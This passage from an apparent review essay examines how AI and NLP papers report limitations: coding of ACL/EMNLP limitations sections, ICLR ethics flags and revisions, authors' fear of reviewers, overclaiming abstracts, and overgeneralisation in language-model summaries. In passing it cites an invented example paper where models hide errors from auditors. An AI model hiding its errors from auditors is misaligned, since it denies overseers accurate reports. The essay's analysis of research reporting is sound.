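The shift towards scope limitations coincided closely with the mandate, but Thaeprasit and colleagues do not credit the mandate with it, because researchers adopted large language models over the same period. Researchers who study other people's models have new limitations to report, such as being unable to afford the largest models or having tried only one way of prompting. Authors would probably have written more about scope in 2025 than in 2020 even if no conference had asked them to.

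The comparison also relies on a small number of early limitations sections, which the researchers do not discuss. Their yearly percentages imply only about 77 sections from 2020 and 88 from 2021, against nearly 6,300 from 2025. With 77 sections, the figure of 30% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the starting point is imprecise, although the increase is too large to be chance.

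The people who wrote those early sections were also volunteers, and they made up less than a tenth of the field. Presumably many of them had a specific weakness in mind that seemed to deserve its own heading. After 2022 everyone had to write a section, including people with no specific weakness to report, and the easiest limitation to report is that one did not test everything. The average section could therefore change a lot without any individual author becoming more or less candid.

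A better study would compare papers by the same authors before and after the mandate, counting caveats anywhere in each paper. This would show whether authors wrote more caveats or just moved their usual ones into the limitations section.

### What authors write around a limitation

Authors also use these sections for material that is not a limitation. Three-quarters of the sections mention future work, 41% justify a weakness (for example by pointing to common practice), and 29% report strong results. Only 5% explicitly warn against reading too much into the findings or using them too early, which Thaeprasit and colleagues call an authorial disclaimer. Such a warning is perhaps the most useful thing an author could add to a safety claim.

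The researchers then compared how often two kinds of passage appeared next to each other with how often this would happen by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the labels within each paper 2,000 times.

| Pattern | Observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Future work, as a share of other material directly after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Justification, as a share of other material directly after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
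| Steps already taken to reduce the problem, as a share of other material directly after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results, as a share of other material directly before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| Strong results, as a share of everything directly before an admission of poor performance | 23.3% | 9.1% |

Thaeprasit and colleagues call the first two patterns a "soft landing", because a plan or an excuse may make the weakness sound less serious. They call strong results before a limitation a "preemptive buffer". The sample is so large that the differences are certainly not due to chance, but most are modest. The exception is poor performance, which authors precede with strong results two and a half times as often as chance would predict.

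Ordinary writing habits could also explain both patterns, since people normally write "our method is accurate, but it is slow" and put plans at the end. Shuffling destroys every kind of order, so the test cannot distinguish these habits from a wish to soften bad news. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm what authors intended, and they did not test whether either pattern makes readers take a limitation less seriously.

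The third pattern helps readers. When authors admit that test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which would inflate its scores, 24% immediately describe something they did about it, twice the chance rate. Someone judging a claim about a model's capabilities needs to know about both the possible leak and the response to it.

Authors can also soften a limitation so much that they never state it. In 2025, 90 sections (1.4%) contained no stated limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found some in which the weakness appeared only as a plan for future work. An author might write that going beyond two datasets "remains an area for future exploration" without saying that the study covered only those two, which leaves the reader to infer it. These papers all count towards the near-perfect compliance figure.

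Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024), in *LimGen*, found that a milder form of this is common. Of the 60 limitations sections they read closely, 32 mixed real constraints with ideas for future research.

### Differences between research areas

Thaeprasit and colleagues conclude, on evidence that is weaker than it looks, that authors in different research areas report limitations in much the same way. If they are right, a reader could apply what is known about the whole field to papers on safety.

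The researchers knew the research area of 6,742 papers, which fell into 29 areas. They paired each area with each of 40 types of limitation, such as machine translation with data scarcity, for a total of 1,160 pairings. Only 32 differed significantly from the field average. The researchers describe the other 97% as showing "field-wide homogeneity".

With 1,160 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 58 would come out significant by chance. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A difference then counts only if chance would produce one that large less than about once in 23,000 tries. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it misses many real differences, particularly in small groups.

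The average area has about 230 papers. If 4% of papers across the field mention a particular weakness, about nine papers in an area of that size would be expected to mention it. Even if none did, the test would not find a significant difference. Half of the 40 types appear in fewer than 4% of sections, so the test could not detect the complete absence of any of them from an average area. It would probably also miss smaller differences in common types, such as 73% of papers in an area stating a scope limitation, compared with 63% across the field.

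A non-significant cell therefore means that the researchers could not detect a difference, which is not evidence that there is none. When they tested the whole table at once, they rejected the hypothesis that all areas are alike and found a medium-sized effect. To show that the areas are alike, they would have to estimate each difference with a margin of error and show that it is too small to matter.

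They have some better evidence that the areas are similar. When they grouped the areas by how often authors reported each type of limitation, 88% of papers fell into one cluster that looked much like the field as a whole. Most areas probably share a rough profile, with scope as the most common limitation, but this is little evidence about the rarer types.

### Interpretability, safety and company papers

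ACL Rolling Review's list of areas includes "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", but has no separate area for safety. A paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) might go under ethics, language modelling or one of several others. Thaeprasit and colleagues use similar areas, so their breakdown has no row for safety.

Two types of limitation stand out in interpretability papers. Researchers in that area mention a lack of interpretability 3.3 times as often as expected, which mostly reflects their subject. They also mention a "theoretical gap" 2.8 times as often as expected. This label covers studies in which something works but the researchers have not proved why or have not isolated the cause. Such gaps matter for safety because a claim to have found the part of a model responsible for deception depends on having isolated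 the cause.

Both results need some caution. Only two papers in the 150-paper test involved the first label, too few to measure agreement, and the test did not cover the second, which was added to the list later. The same caution applies to the main result for ethics papers, that they mention privacy and security risks 2.8 times as often as expected.

Some of the rarer labels also cover weaknesses that matter particularly in safety research. Across all years, 2.0% of sections mention prompt sensitivity, the problem in the bookkeeping study, and 1.8% mention leaked test data. The first figure is bound to be low because many of the papers involve no prompting. Still, readers of an experiment on model behaviour shouldn't assume the authors checked for a weakness just because the paper doesn't mention it. Thaeprasit and colleagues have released their coded sections, so someone could pick out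 the safety papers by title and calculate the rates for those alone.

Employer may also matter, since AI companies publish many of the best-known safety findings. When all the authors worked for large companies, 56.6% of papers stated a scope limitation, compared with 63.6% of papers with no large-company authors. This was the only type of limitation with a statistically significant difference. Company researchers may be less forthcoming, or they may have the money to test more models and so have less to declare. The study's list of large companies came from the Forbes Global 2000, which ranks publicly traded firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2025, so their papers would have been grouped with those that had no large-company authors.

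### Whether authors state the important limitations

A limitations section can name three types of limitation and still omit the most important one. This probably happens fairly often, since researchers told Smith and colleagues that they leave out some known limitations for fear of reviewers. Measuring how often it happens requires comparing limitations sections with independent lists of the papers' weaknesses.

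It also requires a definition of an important limitation. Xu and colleagues propose three criteria: the weakness must affect the validity, reliability or generality of the findings, be something researchers could fix by concrete steps, and reflect the accepted standards of the field. The first criterion suits readers of safety claims. The second suits reviewers better, because it excludes constraints that researchers could not fix, even though these still narrow a finding. For example, if a company refuses outsiders access to its strongest model, a study of its weaker models provides less evidence about the strongest one.

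Peer reviews are the obvious source for an independent list of a paper's limitations. In *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) compared the limitations in 2,802 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 with the criticisms in their public reviews. Using a language model, they extracted an average of about eight limitations from each paper and about ten criticisms from its reviews. The eight are individual points, so they are not comparable with the three types per section at ACL and EMNLP. The comparison does not cover ACL papers because the researchers could not obtain the reviews.

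These averages don't show how much the two lists overlap, which is the main question. All eight of a paper's limitations could be among the reviewers' ten, or none. Al Azher and colleagues designed their study to match both lists against limitations generated by language models, and did not report how often authors and reviewers named the same weakness. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* describes a later system that labels each limitation by origin, such as "Author-stated" or "Peer-review-derived". Such labels would make the overlap easy to count.

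Xu and colleagues' benchmark, LimitGen, does not provide the comparison either. Its "human-written" limitations for 1,000 papers are criticisms from ICLR reviews, not the authors' own statements.

For the other, more original half of LimitGen, the researchers planted serious flaws in 500 language papers, for example by removing a comparison with competing methods or swapping in an unsuitable dataset. After human checks, they had 1,000 examples in which they knew the most serious problem of a certain kind in advance. Human experts identified the type of flaw in 82% to 86% of cases, depending on the scoring method. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so in about half, and did better when it could consult related papers. Current models would surely score higher.

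This design cannot test authors directly, because the flaws were added after they had finished writing. But researchers could adapt it by collecting findings that later failed on other models or under other conditions, and checking whether the original authors had listed that particular failure as a risk in their limitations section. Nobody seems to have done this for ACL or EMNLP papers, although thousands of these sections are now available.

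Missing comparisons and missing tests of individual components are standard complaints on Xu and colleagues' list, which is based on peer reviews. Yet only 6% of limitations sections received Thaeprasit and colleagues' label for unfair or incomplete evaluation, which covers both faults. Authors may be more willing to admit that they left something out of scope than that they tested something badly. Or they may have fixed such faults after reviewers complained, since all these papers were eventually accepted. The published versions alone cannot show which explanation is right.

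There is better evidence that the sections give readers new information. In their close reading of 60 papers, Faizullah and colleagues also asked whether a reader could deduce the stated limitations from the rest of the text. They found that a reader could do so fully for 12 papers, partly for 35 and not at all for 13. They conclude that the limitations are not straightforward to deduce in over half of the papers, though by their own figures deducing them was at least partly difficult in four-fifths. These proportions are rough, because they chose the papers for variety rather than at random and do not report how well their readers agreed.

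The same readers judged the limitations fully relevant to the paper in 37 cases, partly relevant in 20 and irrelevant in three. Most sections therefore contain at least some relevant information that is hard to find elsewhere in the paper. This supports the mandate, provided that people read the section. Those who stop at the conclusion will often miss a caveat that they could not have worked out from a careful reading of the earlier pages.

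## Ethics flags at ICLR and authors' fear of reviewers

Reviewers are usually the first outsiders to read a paper's limitations section or ethics statement, and the only readers who can keep the paper out of the conference. Authors therefore write them partly for reviewers. This can help later readers when a reviewer insists on a missing caveat, but authors may also leave out a caveat for fear that a reviewer would use it against them.

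### Following flagged papers to their next version

An ethics flag is a reviewer's formal mark that a submission raises an ethical concern. When NeurIPS accepted a paper conditionally, it could hold the authors to the changes they had promised. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied authors with less reason to keep their promises. ICLR had rejected their flagged papers, or they had withdrawn them, and they later released new versions.

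The researchers chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 of them. The number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

The later versions were hard to find because authors often change the title, the abstract and even the list of coauthors before resubmitting. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 results by similarity and kept the 601 best matches. They then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 they judged to be the same project.

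For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and put the result in one of five categories.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording (limitations, discussion of harms, or claims) | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
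| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

The authors did not change the research itself in 83% of the papers. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing details that identified people, obtaining approval from an ethics board or adding a safety evaluation.

Flags may have influenced more or fewer authors than the 17% who changed their research. The number may be lower because researchers often keep working on rejected papers, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often they make such changes unprompted. It may be higher because, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, the study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version of 1,411 papers. If authors had dropped 5% of those because of a flag, that would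 be about 70 projects, nearly as many as the 76 that changed. Many of the 1,411 probably have no later version because they are recent, since 44% of all the flags date from 2026 and those authors had had little time to publish again.

The coding also required judgement. Four researchers did it by hand and met regularly to calibrate their labels, but they do not report how often they agreed. The results come from a single conference, though Nishi and colleagues expect the same pattern at others, perhaps with different percentages.

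A low figure doesn't necessarily show bad faith either. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021), a study from outside machine learning, found that reviewers' criticisms in general had a limited effect on papers' content. Reviewers can also be wrong. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that in six of them the relevant ethical practice was already in place, so some of the 217 papers that did not change may not have needed to.

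### Promises made in rebuttals

At ICLR, authors respond to reviews in a rebuttal, after which reviewers can still change their scores. In the 25 histories, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and partly conceded the point, but some of the concessions were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to reviewers losing their leverage once a paper is rejected. Reviewers at the next conference may never raise the concern. In most of the histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it.

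This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers don't say how many of the 25 papers lost a concession, and only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview. One said that reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but barely changed the methods and results, compared reviewing to a coin flip. None of the three described deliberately dropping a promise. Authors may also forget a promise, or decide months later that the reviewer was mistaken.

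Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the concern again. Authors probably wouldn't volunteer this. When ACL let authors attach earlier reviews in 2023, 754 submissions were declared resubmissions, but only 243 submissions included old reviews (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023, *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*). Rogers and colleagues infer that most resubmitting authors preferred to start afresh.

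ACL Rolling Review already applies a version of the proposal to all criticisms, not just ethical ones. Authors who resubmit a paper must link to the previous submission and, since December 2024, summarise what they have changed. Even reviewers who are new to the paper can see the old reviews once they have submitted their own. But authors can still avoid the earlier criticism by submitting the paper to a different conference.

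### When only the wording changes

Nishi and colleagues want ethics review to make research safer, so they do not count rewording a paper as changing the research. But rewording may be exactly what readers of a safety claim need.

Suppose a revision of the invented bookkeeping paper adds the commercial pressure to the title and both results to the abstract, with no new experiments. It would count as mainly rhetorical under this coding scheme. Yet few new experiments would do as much to stop readers from misunderstanding the finding.

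Some of the 153 papers in that category may have improved by narrowing a claim, while others may have only added a paragraph about misuse. The published figures don't show how many did each, because the category combines limitations, harms and claims. Someone would have to go back to the papers, count how many narrowed a claim, and check whether they did so in the abstract or on a back page.

Rewording can also leave readers with less information. One of the three interviewees said that reviewers had focused on one aspect of the paper and that the authors "decided to just cut it out completely". If authors delete a weak experiment because reviewers criticized it, readers won't learn that it was tried.

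### Why authors hold limitations back

While developing their REAL ML exercises, Smith and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and six people from neighbouring fields, and surveyed four more researchers. Over half of the participants brought up the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One disclosed only a few of the limitations they knew of, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another usually stopped at three or four, partly for the same reason.

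The participant whose field was closest to AI safety worked on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and trustworthy AI. This researcher considered some limitations important because of their possible effects on society, but left them out because other machine-learning papers did not mention such things. This norm was enough to discourage disclosure, even without a hostile reviewer.

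Several participants had played down limits on how widely their results applied. One said, "you want to overemphasize your generalizability—even if it isn't necessarily true". This is worse for readers than a short limitations section because it also affects the claims in the abstract and introduction.

These interviews are dated, because Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine-learning venue that required a limitations section when they published them in 2022. They recruited largely through social media and their own networks, and suspect that their participants were more open about limitations than most researchers. If so, the typical author of the time may have withheld more. In 2026, *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* still gives fear of rejection as a reason for missing limitations, but it relies on earlier work for this claim. Nobody seems to have repeated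 the interviews at a conference that requires a limitations section.

A mandate might reduce the fear, because including a limitations section draws attention to a paper's faults only when the section is optional. Authors would still choose how frank to be, and the bookkeeping authors would give a reviewer much more to criticize by reporting both results than by vaguely mentioning the wording of the prompt. But as one of Smith and colleagues' participants pointed out, reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations as well as too many.

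### Whether reviewers punish honesty

ACL Rolling Review gives the most specific instructions of the venues that tell reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations. Its list of common faults in reviews includes an entry, "Limitations != weaknesses", against simply copying the authors' stated limitations into the review as reasons to reject. A reviewer who thinks a limitation invalidates the whole paper has to explain why. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report such faults to the area chair, who oversees the reviewing of their paper.

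The same guidelines ask reviewers to watch for overbroad claims, such as conclusions about language models in general from a paper that tested only models of a certain size. They also say that authors should state important limitations in the abstract and introduction. A reviewer who followed these guidelines would reward an author for putting a caveat where most readers would see it.

Not all reviewers follow the guidelines. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, examined 684 reviews that ACL Rolling Review collected in 2022. The year before, ACL Rolling Review had warned reviewers against 14 lazy reasons for dismissing a paper, such as that the results are not surprising. The researchers still found many of them, most often unjustified demands for extra experiments. One reviewer complained that the authors had tested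 their method "on German data only".

When authors admit in the limitations section that they tested only one language, a reviewer can very easily make that complaint. But Purkayastha and colleagues had no category for criticisms taken from the authors' own limitations, and ACL Rolling Review did not yet require the section. Their work shows that reviewers ignore some instructions, but not how they treat authors who admit limitations.

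ACL 2023 offers better evidence, because it had both a compulsory limitations section and a system for authors to complain about reviews. Authors complained about 12.9% of reviews. The form offered ten types of complaint, none of them about limitations, so an author complaining about that would probably have chosen either lazy criticisms (5.4% of reviews) or "other" (1.3%). Even if all the complaints of those two types had been about limitations, they would cover fewer than 7% of reviews.

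That suggests authors rarely caught reviewers openly penalizing them for the limitations they disclosed, but it cannot rule out an unstated penalty. A reviewer may read a frank limitations section, think slightly less of the paper and give it a 3 instead of a 4 without saying why, which would leave the author with nothing to complain about.

Authors cannot learn much from their own rejections either, because reviewing is inconsistent. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently reviewed 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An author whose paper is rejected may blame its candid limitations section when the cause was bad luck. Authors could therefore keep fearing reviewers even if reviewers followed their instructions perfectly.

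*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the source of that description of the NeurIPS experiment, comes closer to a direct test, but the disclosure it covers is authors' use of AI in their research. It found no evidence that AI reviewers penalized authors for disclosing this, as long as the AI had only assisted.

 It did not compare these AI reviewers with human ones.

The paper also notes that when a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, only a submission's rank matters. So if reviewers marked every paper down equally for its limitations section, a mandate would leave the ranking unchanged and nobody would lose by complying. But if they marked frank sections down more than vague ones, authors would still have a reason to be vague.

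Organisers could settle this by randomly assigning reviewers a version of the same paper with either a frank or a vague limitations section, then comparing the scores. In 2022, Smith and colleagues called for research on how reviewers respond to greater openness, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

### A compulsory ethics section in security research

USENIX, an association for computing research, introduced a similar mandate for its 2025 computer security conference. It required all authors to discuss the ethics of their work, even if they thought the subject did not apply to them, and gave them an extra page for this and for a statement on sharing data and code.

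Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that the rule surprised many authors. In the first round of submissions, the organisers rejected over 20% of papers, mainly for lacking an ethics section. The high compliance figure at EMNLP covers only accepted papers, so it leaves out any authors who missed the new rule and were rejected.

Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences for terms related to ethics. In 2024, before the mandate, 22.3% of the papers contained such terms, and the figure for USENIX Security was 28.3%. The mandate therefore made many authors write about ethics who otherwise would not have. One organiser argued that this was the point, because the worst problems occur in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics is relevant.

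Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers in the field about such rules. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one had thought about ethics more for USENIX than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior interviewee warned that strict enforcement could encourage this, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse weak passwords.

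The interviews show that a mandate can produce both reflection and boilerplate, but 20 volunteers are not enough to establish which is more common. The volunteers probably also care more about research ethics than most, since they agreed to discuss it for an hour. Hantke and colleagues did not analyse the ethics sections that authors wrote under the new rule.

A separate ethics section may also disadvantage readers. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) analysed 1,154 papers from 2024 and found a few in which the authors included no ethics section but explained their ethical decisions at each step of the method. Readers of those papers see each explanation next to the procedure it concerns. If authors now move this material to the back to satisfy the rule, organisers will be able to check it more easily, but readers will be more likely to miss it.

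The interviewees also described the problem that Nishi and colleagues found at ICLR. One had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. Many wanted the conferences to agree on a common standard. This may be starting to happen, since CCS, another of the four, refers authors to the USENIX ethics policy in its 2026 template.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory but letting authors exempt themselves after answering a few questions about who their work affects and how. Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, though Barnett and colleagues want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist.

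## What abstracts and machine summaries of AI papers leave out

Reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper, but many other people read only the abstract, and a growing number read a summary written by a language model. A limitations section helps these readers only if its main caveats also appear in the abstract or summary they read.

The obvious test would be to count how many of the caveats in AI safety papers' limitations sections also appear in their abstracts. Nobody seems to have done this, although the coded sections that Thaeprasit and colleagues released would supply half the data for ACL and EMNLP papers. Checklist answers are a poor substitute. Tsoy, for example, answered "Yes" to the NeurIPS question on claims without mentioning that the abstract omits the exclusion of catastrophic risks.

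The studies that do exist cover neighbouring questions, mostly in other fields.

### An audit of papers that test language models

In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor examined whether abstracts describe the AI systems that researchers tested. They searched OpenAlex, the index Nishi and colleagues also used, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 candidates. To qualify, a paper had to test at least one named language model on an applied task and report a numerical result. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, applied these criteria to the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers. About a third were in medicine, and the rest were in law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a large mixed category.

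The sample is large but incomplete. The researchers checked a random selection of papers that their search had missed and estimated that they had found about 60% of the relevant papers in two of OpenAlex's subject areas. They could get usable full texts for only 4,766 papers. The study also has no separate category for safety research, so its figures may not hold for AI safety claims.

DeepSeek also sorted the abstracts by whether the conclusion was about the tested model or about AI in general ("class-level"). It labelled about 42% of them class-level, but the published estimate is 52.5% because it corrects for DeepSeek's mistakes. Gringras and Salahshoor independently labelled a sample of abstracts, which gave them a reference set of 231. Compared with this set, DeepSeek rarely called an abstract class-level when it was not, but it missed about a quarter of those that were.

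The correction works backwards from these error rates. Suppose that 525 of 1,000 abstracts make class-level claims. If DeepSeek catches three-quarters of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 475, it flags about 394 plus 24, or 418 abstracts, which is about 42%. The researchers apply the same idea abstract by abstract.

The estimate is not precise to a decimal place, and "about half" is a fair summary of it. When the two researchers disagreed about a label, a language model settled the disagreement under Gringras's direction. Using only one researcher's labels would give 50.2%, and using only the other's would give 58.6%. The mixed category contains well over a third of the papers but only two abstracts from the reference set, and leaving that category uncorrected lowers the overall figure to 48.5%.

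The share of abstracts that make class-level claims also seems to be rising. In the hand-labelled sample, it was 42.4% for 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for 2025 and 2026.

None of these figures is an error rate, because the audit counts general conclusions whether or not the evidence supports them. A conclusion drawn from a dozen leading models may be reasonable, but it is counted the same as one drawn from a single outdated model.

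### Details missing from the abstract and the paper

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. The setting can greatly affect how well a model does, so readers need to know which one the researchers used. Of 1,044 papers on models with this feature, only 23 (2.2%) reported the setting in the abstract. Of 524 such papers with full text available, 111 (21.2%) reported it anywhere in the text.

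The tenfold difference is only approximate, because the two counts cover different sets of papers. Only the full-text count includes papers on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example. A footnote in the audit allows a better comparison by giving abstract figures for the papers whose full text the researchers could read.

| Detail | Stated in the abstract | Stated in the full text | Same papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
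| How the researchers prompted the model | 21.0% | 71.9% | Largely |
| When they ran the tests | 3.0% | 18.4% | Largely |
| Whether reasoning was on | 2.2% | 21.2% | Partly |

Most authors describe their prompting approach in the paper, so this detail is mainly lost in the abstract. The other two details are often missing from the paper as well. About four times in five, a reader can't find out from the full text whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. An abstract need not list them all, but when authors leave a test condition out of the whole paper, later readers have no caveat to repeat.

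### Missing caveats that make AI look weaker

In this literature, missing caveats may more often lead readers to underestimate AI's capabilities than to overestimate its capabilities or risks, because researchers tend to test old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* measures how far behind these models are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

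The size of this gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. When a paper gave no test date, the researchers generally assumed 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

An abstract that says "language models fail at legal reasoning" may describe a model that was already outdated when the researchers tested it. In a safety paper, the same omission could lead readers to underestimate a danger. For example, researchers might find that a small model without tools cannot plan a cyberattack, but write in the abstract that "language models" cannot. By contrast, leaving out the sentence about the client in the invented bookkeeping paper makes models look more deceptive than the experiment showed.

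Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would lag further behind the best models than papers with positive ones, but they found no evidence of this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

They also did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say that any result is wrong or would change with a better model. As they put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They illustrate how much test conditions might matter with a coding benchmark on which a strong model solved 80.8% of the problems. They estimate that this would fall to 9.9% after nine downgrades, such as using a weaker model or removing its tools. The estimate is rough because they had direct measurements for only three of the nine downgrades, and each of those three also involved a change of model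 version.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

The audit comes with a proposed 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test existing models. Its authors suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items:

- the exact version of the model;
- the kind of capability the paper claims to measure, such as that of the best available AI or of a cheaper tier, which must fit the model tested;
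- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

They estimate that this would take only about two sentences in the methods section. The requirement is more specific than NeurIPS's question on limitations, and a "Yes" with a section number would not satisfy it. But people who read only abstracts will not see those two sentences. The last item on the checklist, on whether the conclusions match the evidence, could help these readers more, but it is not one of the three grounds for rejection. A rule that authors name the tested models in the abstract would inform them directly and usually add only a few words.

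The proposal is also unfinished. The full specification, published separately, would require rejecting papers that omit the model version or test date, and the researchers have not yet reconciled the two rules.

### How strongly abstracts state the main result

An abstract can name every model and still sound too certain. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The articles came from eight journals owned by one publisher, MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI, read each article and rated the strength of the claim in each section on a scale from 1 to 10.

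In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in all three sections.

This is indirect evidence about AI papers. None of the journals specialises in AI, though *Electronics* is fairly close. Machine-learning papers often have no discussion section, and at the ACL conferences the caveats go into a limitations section, which Thelwall did not rate. Claim strength is also different from the presence of caveats, because an author could cautiously write that a model "may sometimes" hide errors without mentioning the one sentence in the prompt that made it do so.

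Thelwall used only one model as the rater and did not compare its ratings with people's, reasoning that the study was about how models read papers. But the model had the full article and gave all three ratings at once, so its ratings may reflect an expectation that discussions are more cautious. A model given only the abstract, which is the situation that worries Thelwall, might have rated it differently. The general pattern is still plausible, and medical researchers have studied a similar gap between abstracts and discussions.

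### Bolder abstracts at ICLR

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate bold writing from strong results in machine-learning papers, since an author with an impressive result has good reason to sound confident. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, they extracted the methods and results and had a language model use them to write 30 new abstracts in different styles. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one with the stronger claims. Because a paper's abstracts all described the same findings, any difference in the strength of their claims should come from the writing.

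The score is relevant to caveats because the researchers define a weaker style partly as one that specifies where a method applies and emphasises its limitations. People with computer science degrees checked 69 of the comparisons, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 88%.

Scores rose sharply after 2023, which the researchers attribute mostly to authors using language models to help them write. Among submissions from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that language models wrote 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. Two-thirds of the 30 language-model styles also produced bolder abstracts than the human originals.

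Papers with bolder abstracts did not get better review scores, but they did get more citations. A one-point increase in the style score was associated with about 25 more citations, after controlling for review scores, subfield and year. If this holds generally, putting a caveat in the abstract is unlikely to lower a paper's review scores but may reduce its citations. The findings people hear about may also tend to be those with the least cautious abstracts.

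A bold abstract can be accurate, so the study does not show that overclaiming leads to more citations. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate overclaiming by comparing each abstract with the paper's methods and results. Papers with higher ratings had fewer citations. This result is not strong evidence, because the ratings were crude and most papers got a 2 or 3 out of 10.

### What language models do to a conclusion

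A language model can also drop caveats when it summarizes a paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, producing 4,900 summaries. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: describing a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

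One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. A summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, but omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

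The most quoted result is that three models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The range covers three different prompts for each model. Each percentage is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of original abstracts that already had one. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise them, 65 of its summaries contained one, which gives a figure of 45%.

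One of those prompts, which told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models. DeepSeek's figure rose from 26% with the simple prompt to 67%. The Claude models' summaries were the most faithful and did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

For the 100 full articles, all medical, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so this does not mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as common. For instance, if half of the experts' summaries had one, 83% of the models' would.

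Machine summaries might broaden the conclusions of AI papers less, because the abstracts are often broad already. Half of the 200 abstracts came from general science journals, and 88 of those 100 already had a broad conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised that number only to 91, but raised it from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts. The three models with the worst figures summarised only medical abstracts. A summary can't broaden "Language models hide errors from auditors" much, though it could still omit the number of models or the wording of the prompt.

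Other research is more favourable to machine summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists earlier findings that people often prefer them to human summaries and that they contain fewer invented facts, though it questions some of the methods behind this view. The two sets of findings are compatible. The sentence about dulaglutide, for example, contains no invented drug, disease or patient group, and a hurried reader might well prefer it to the original.

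### Newer systems

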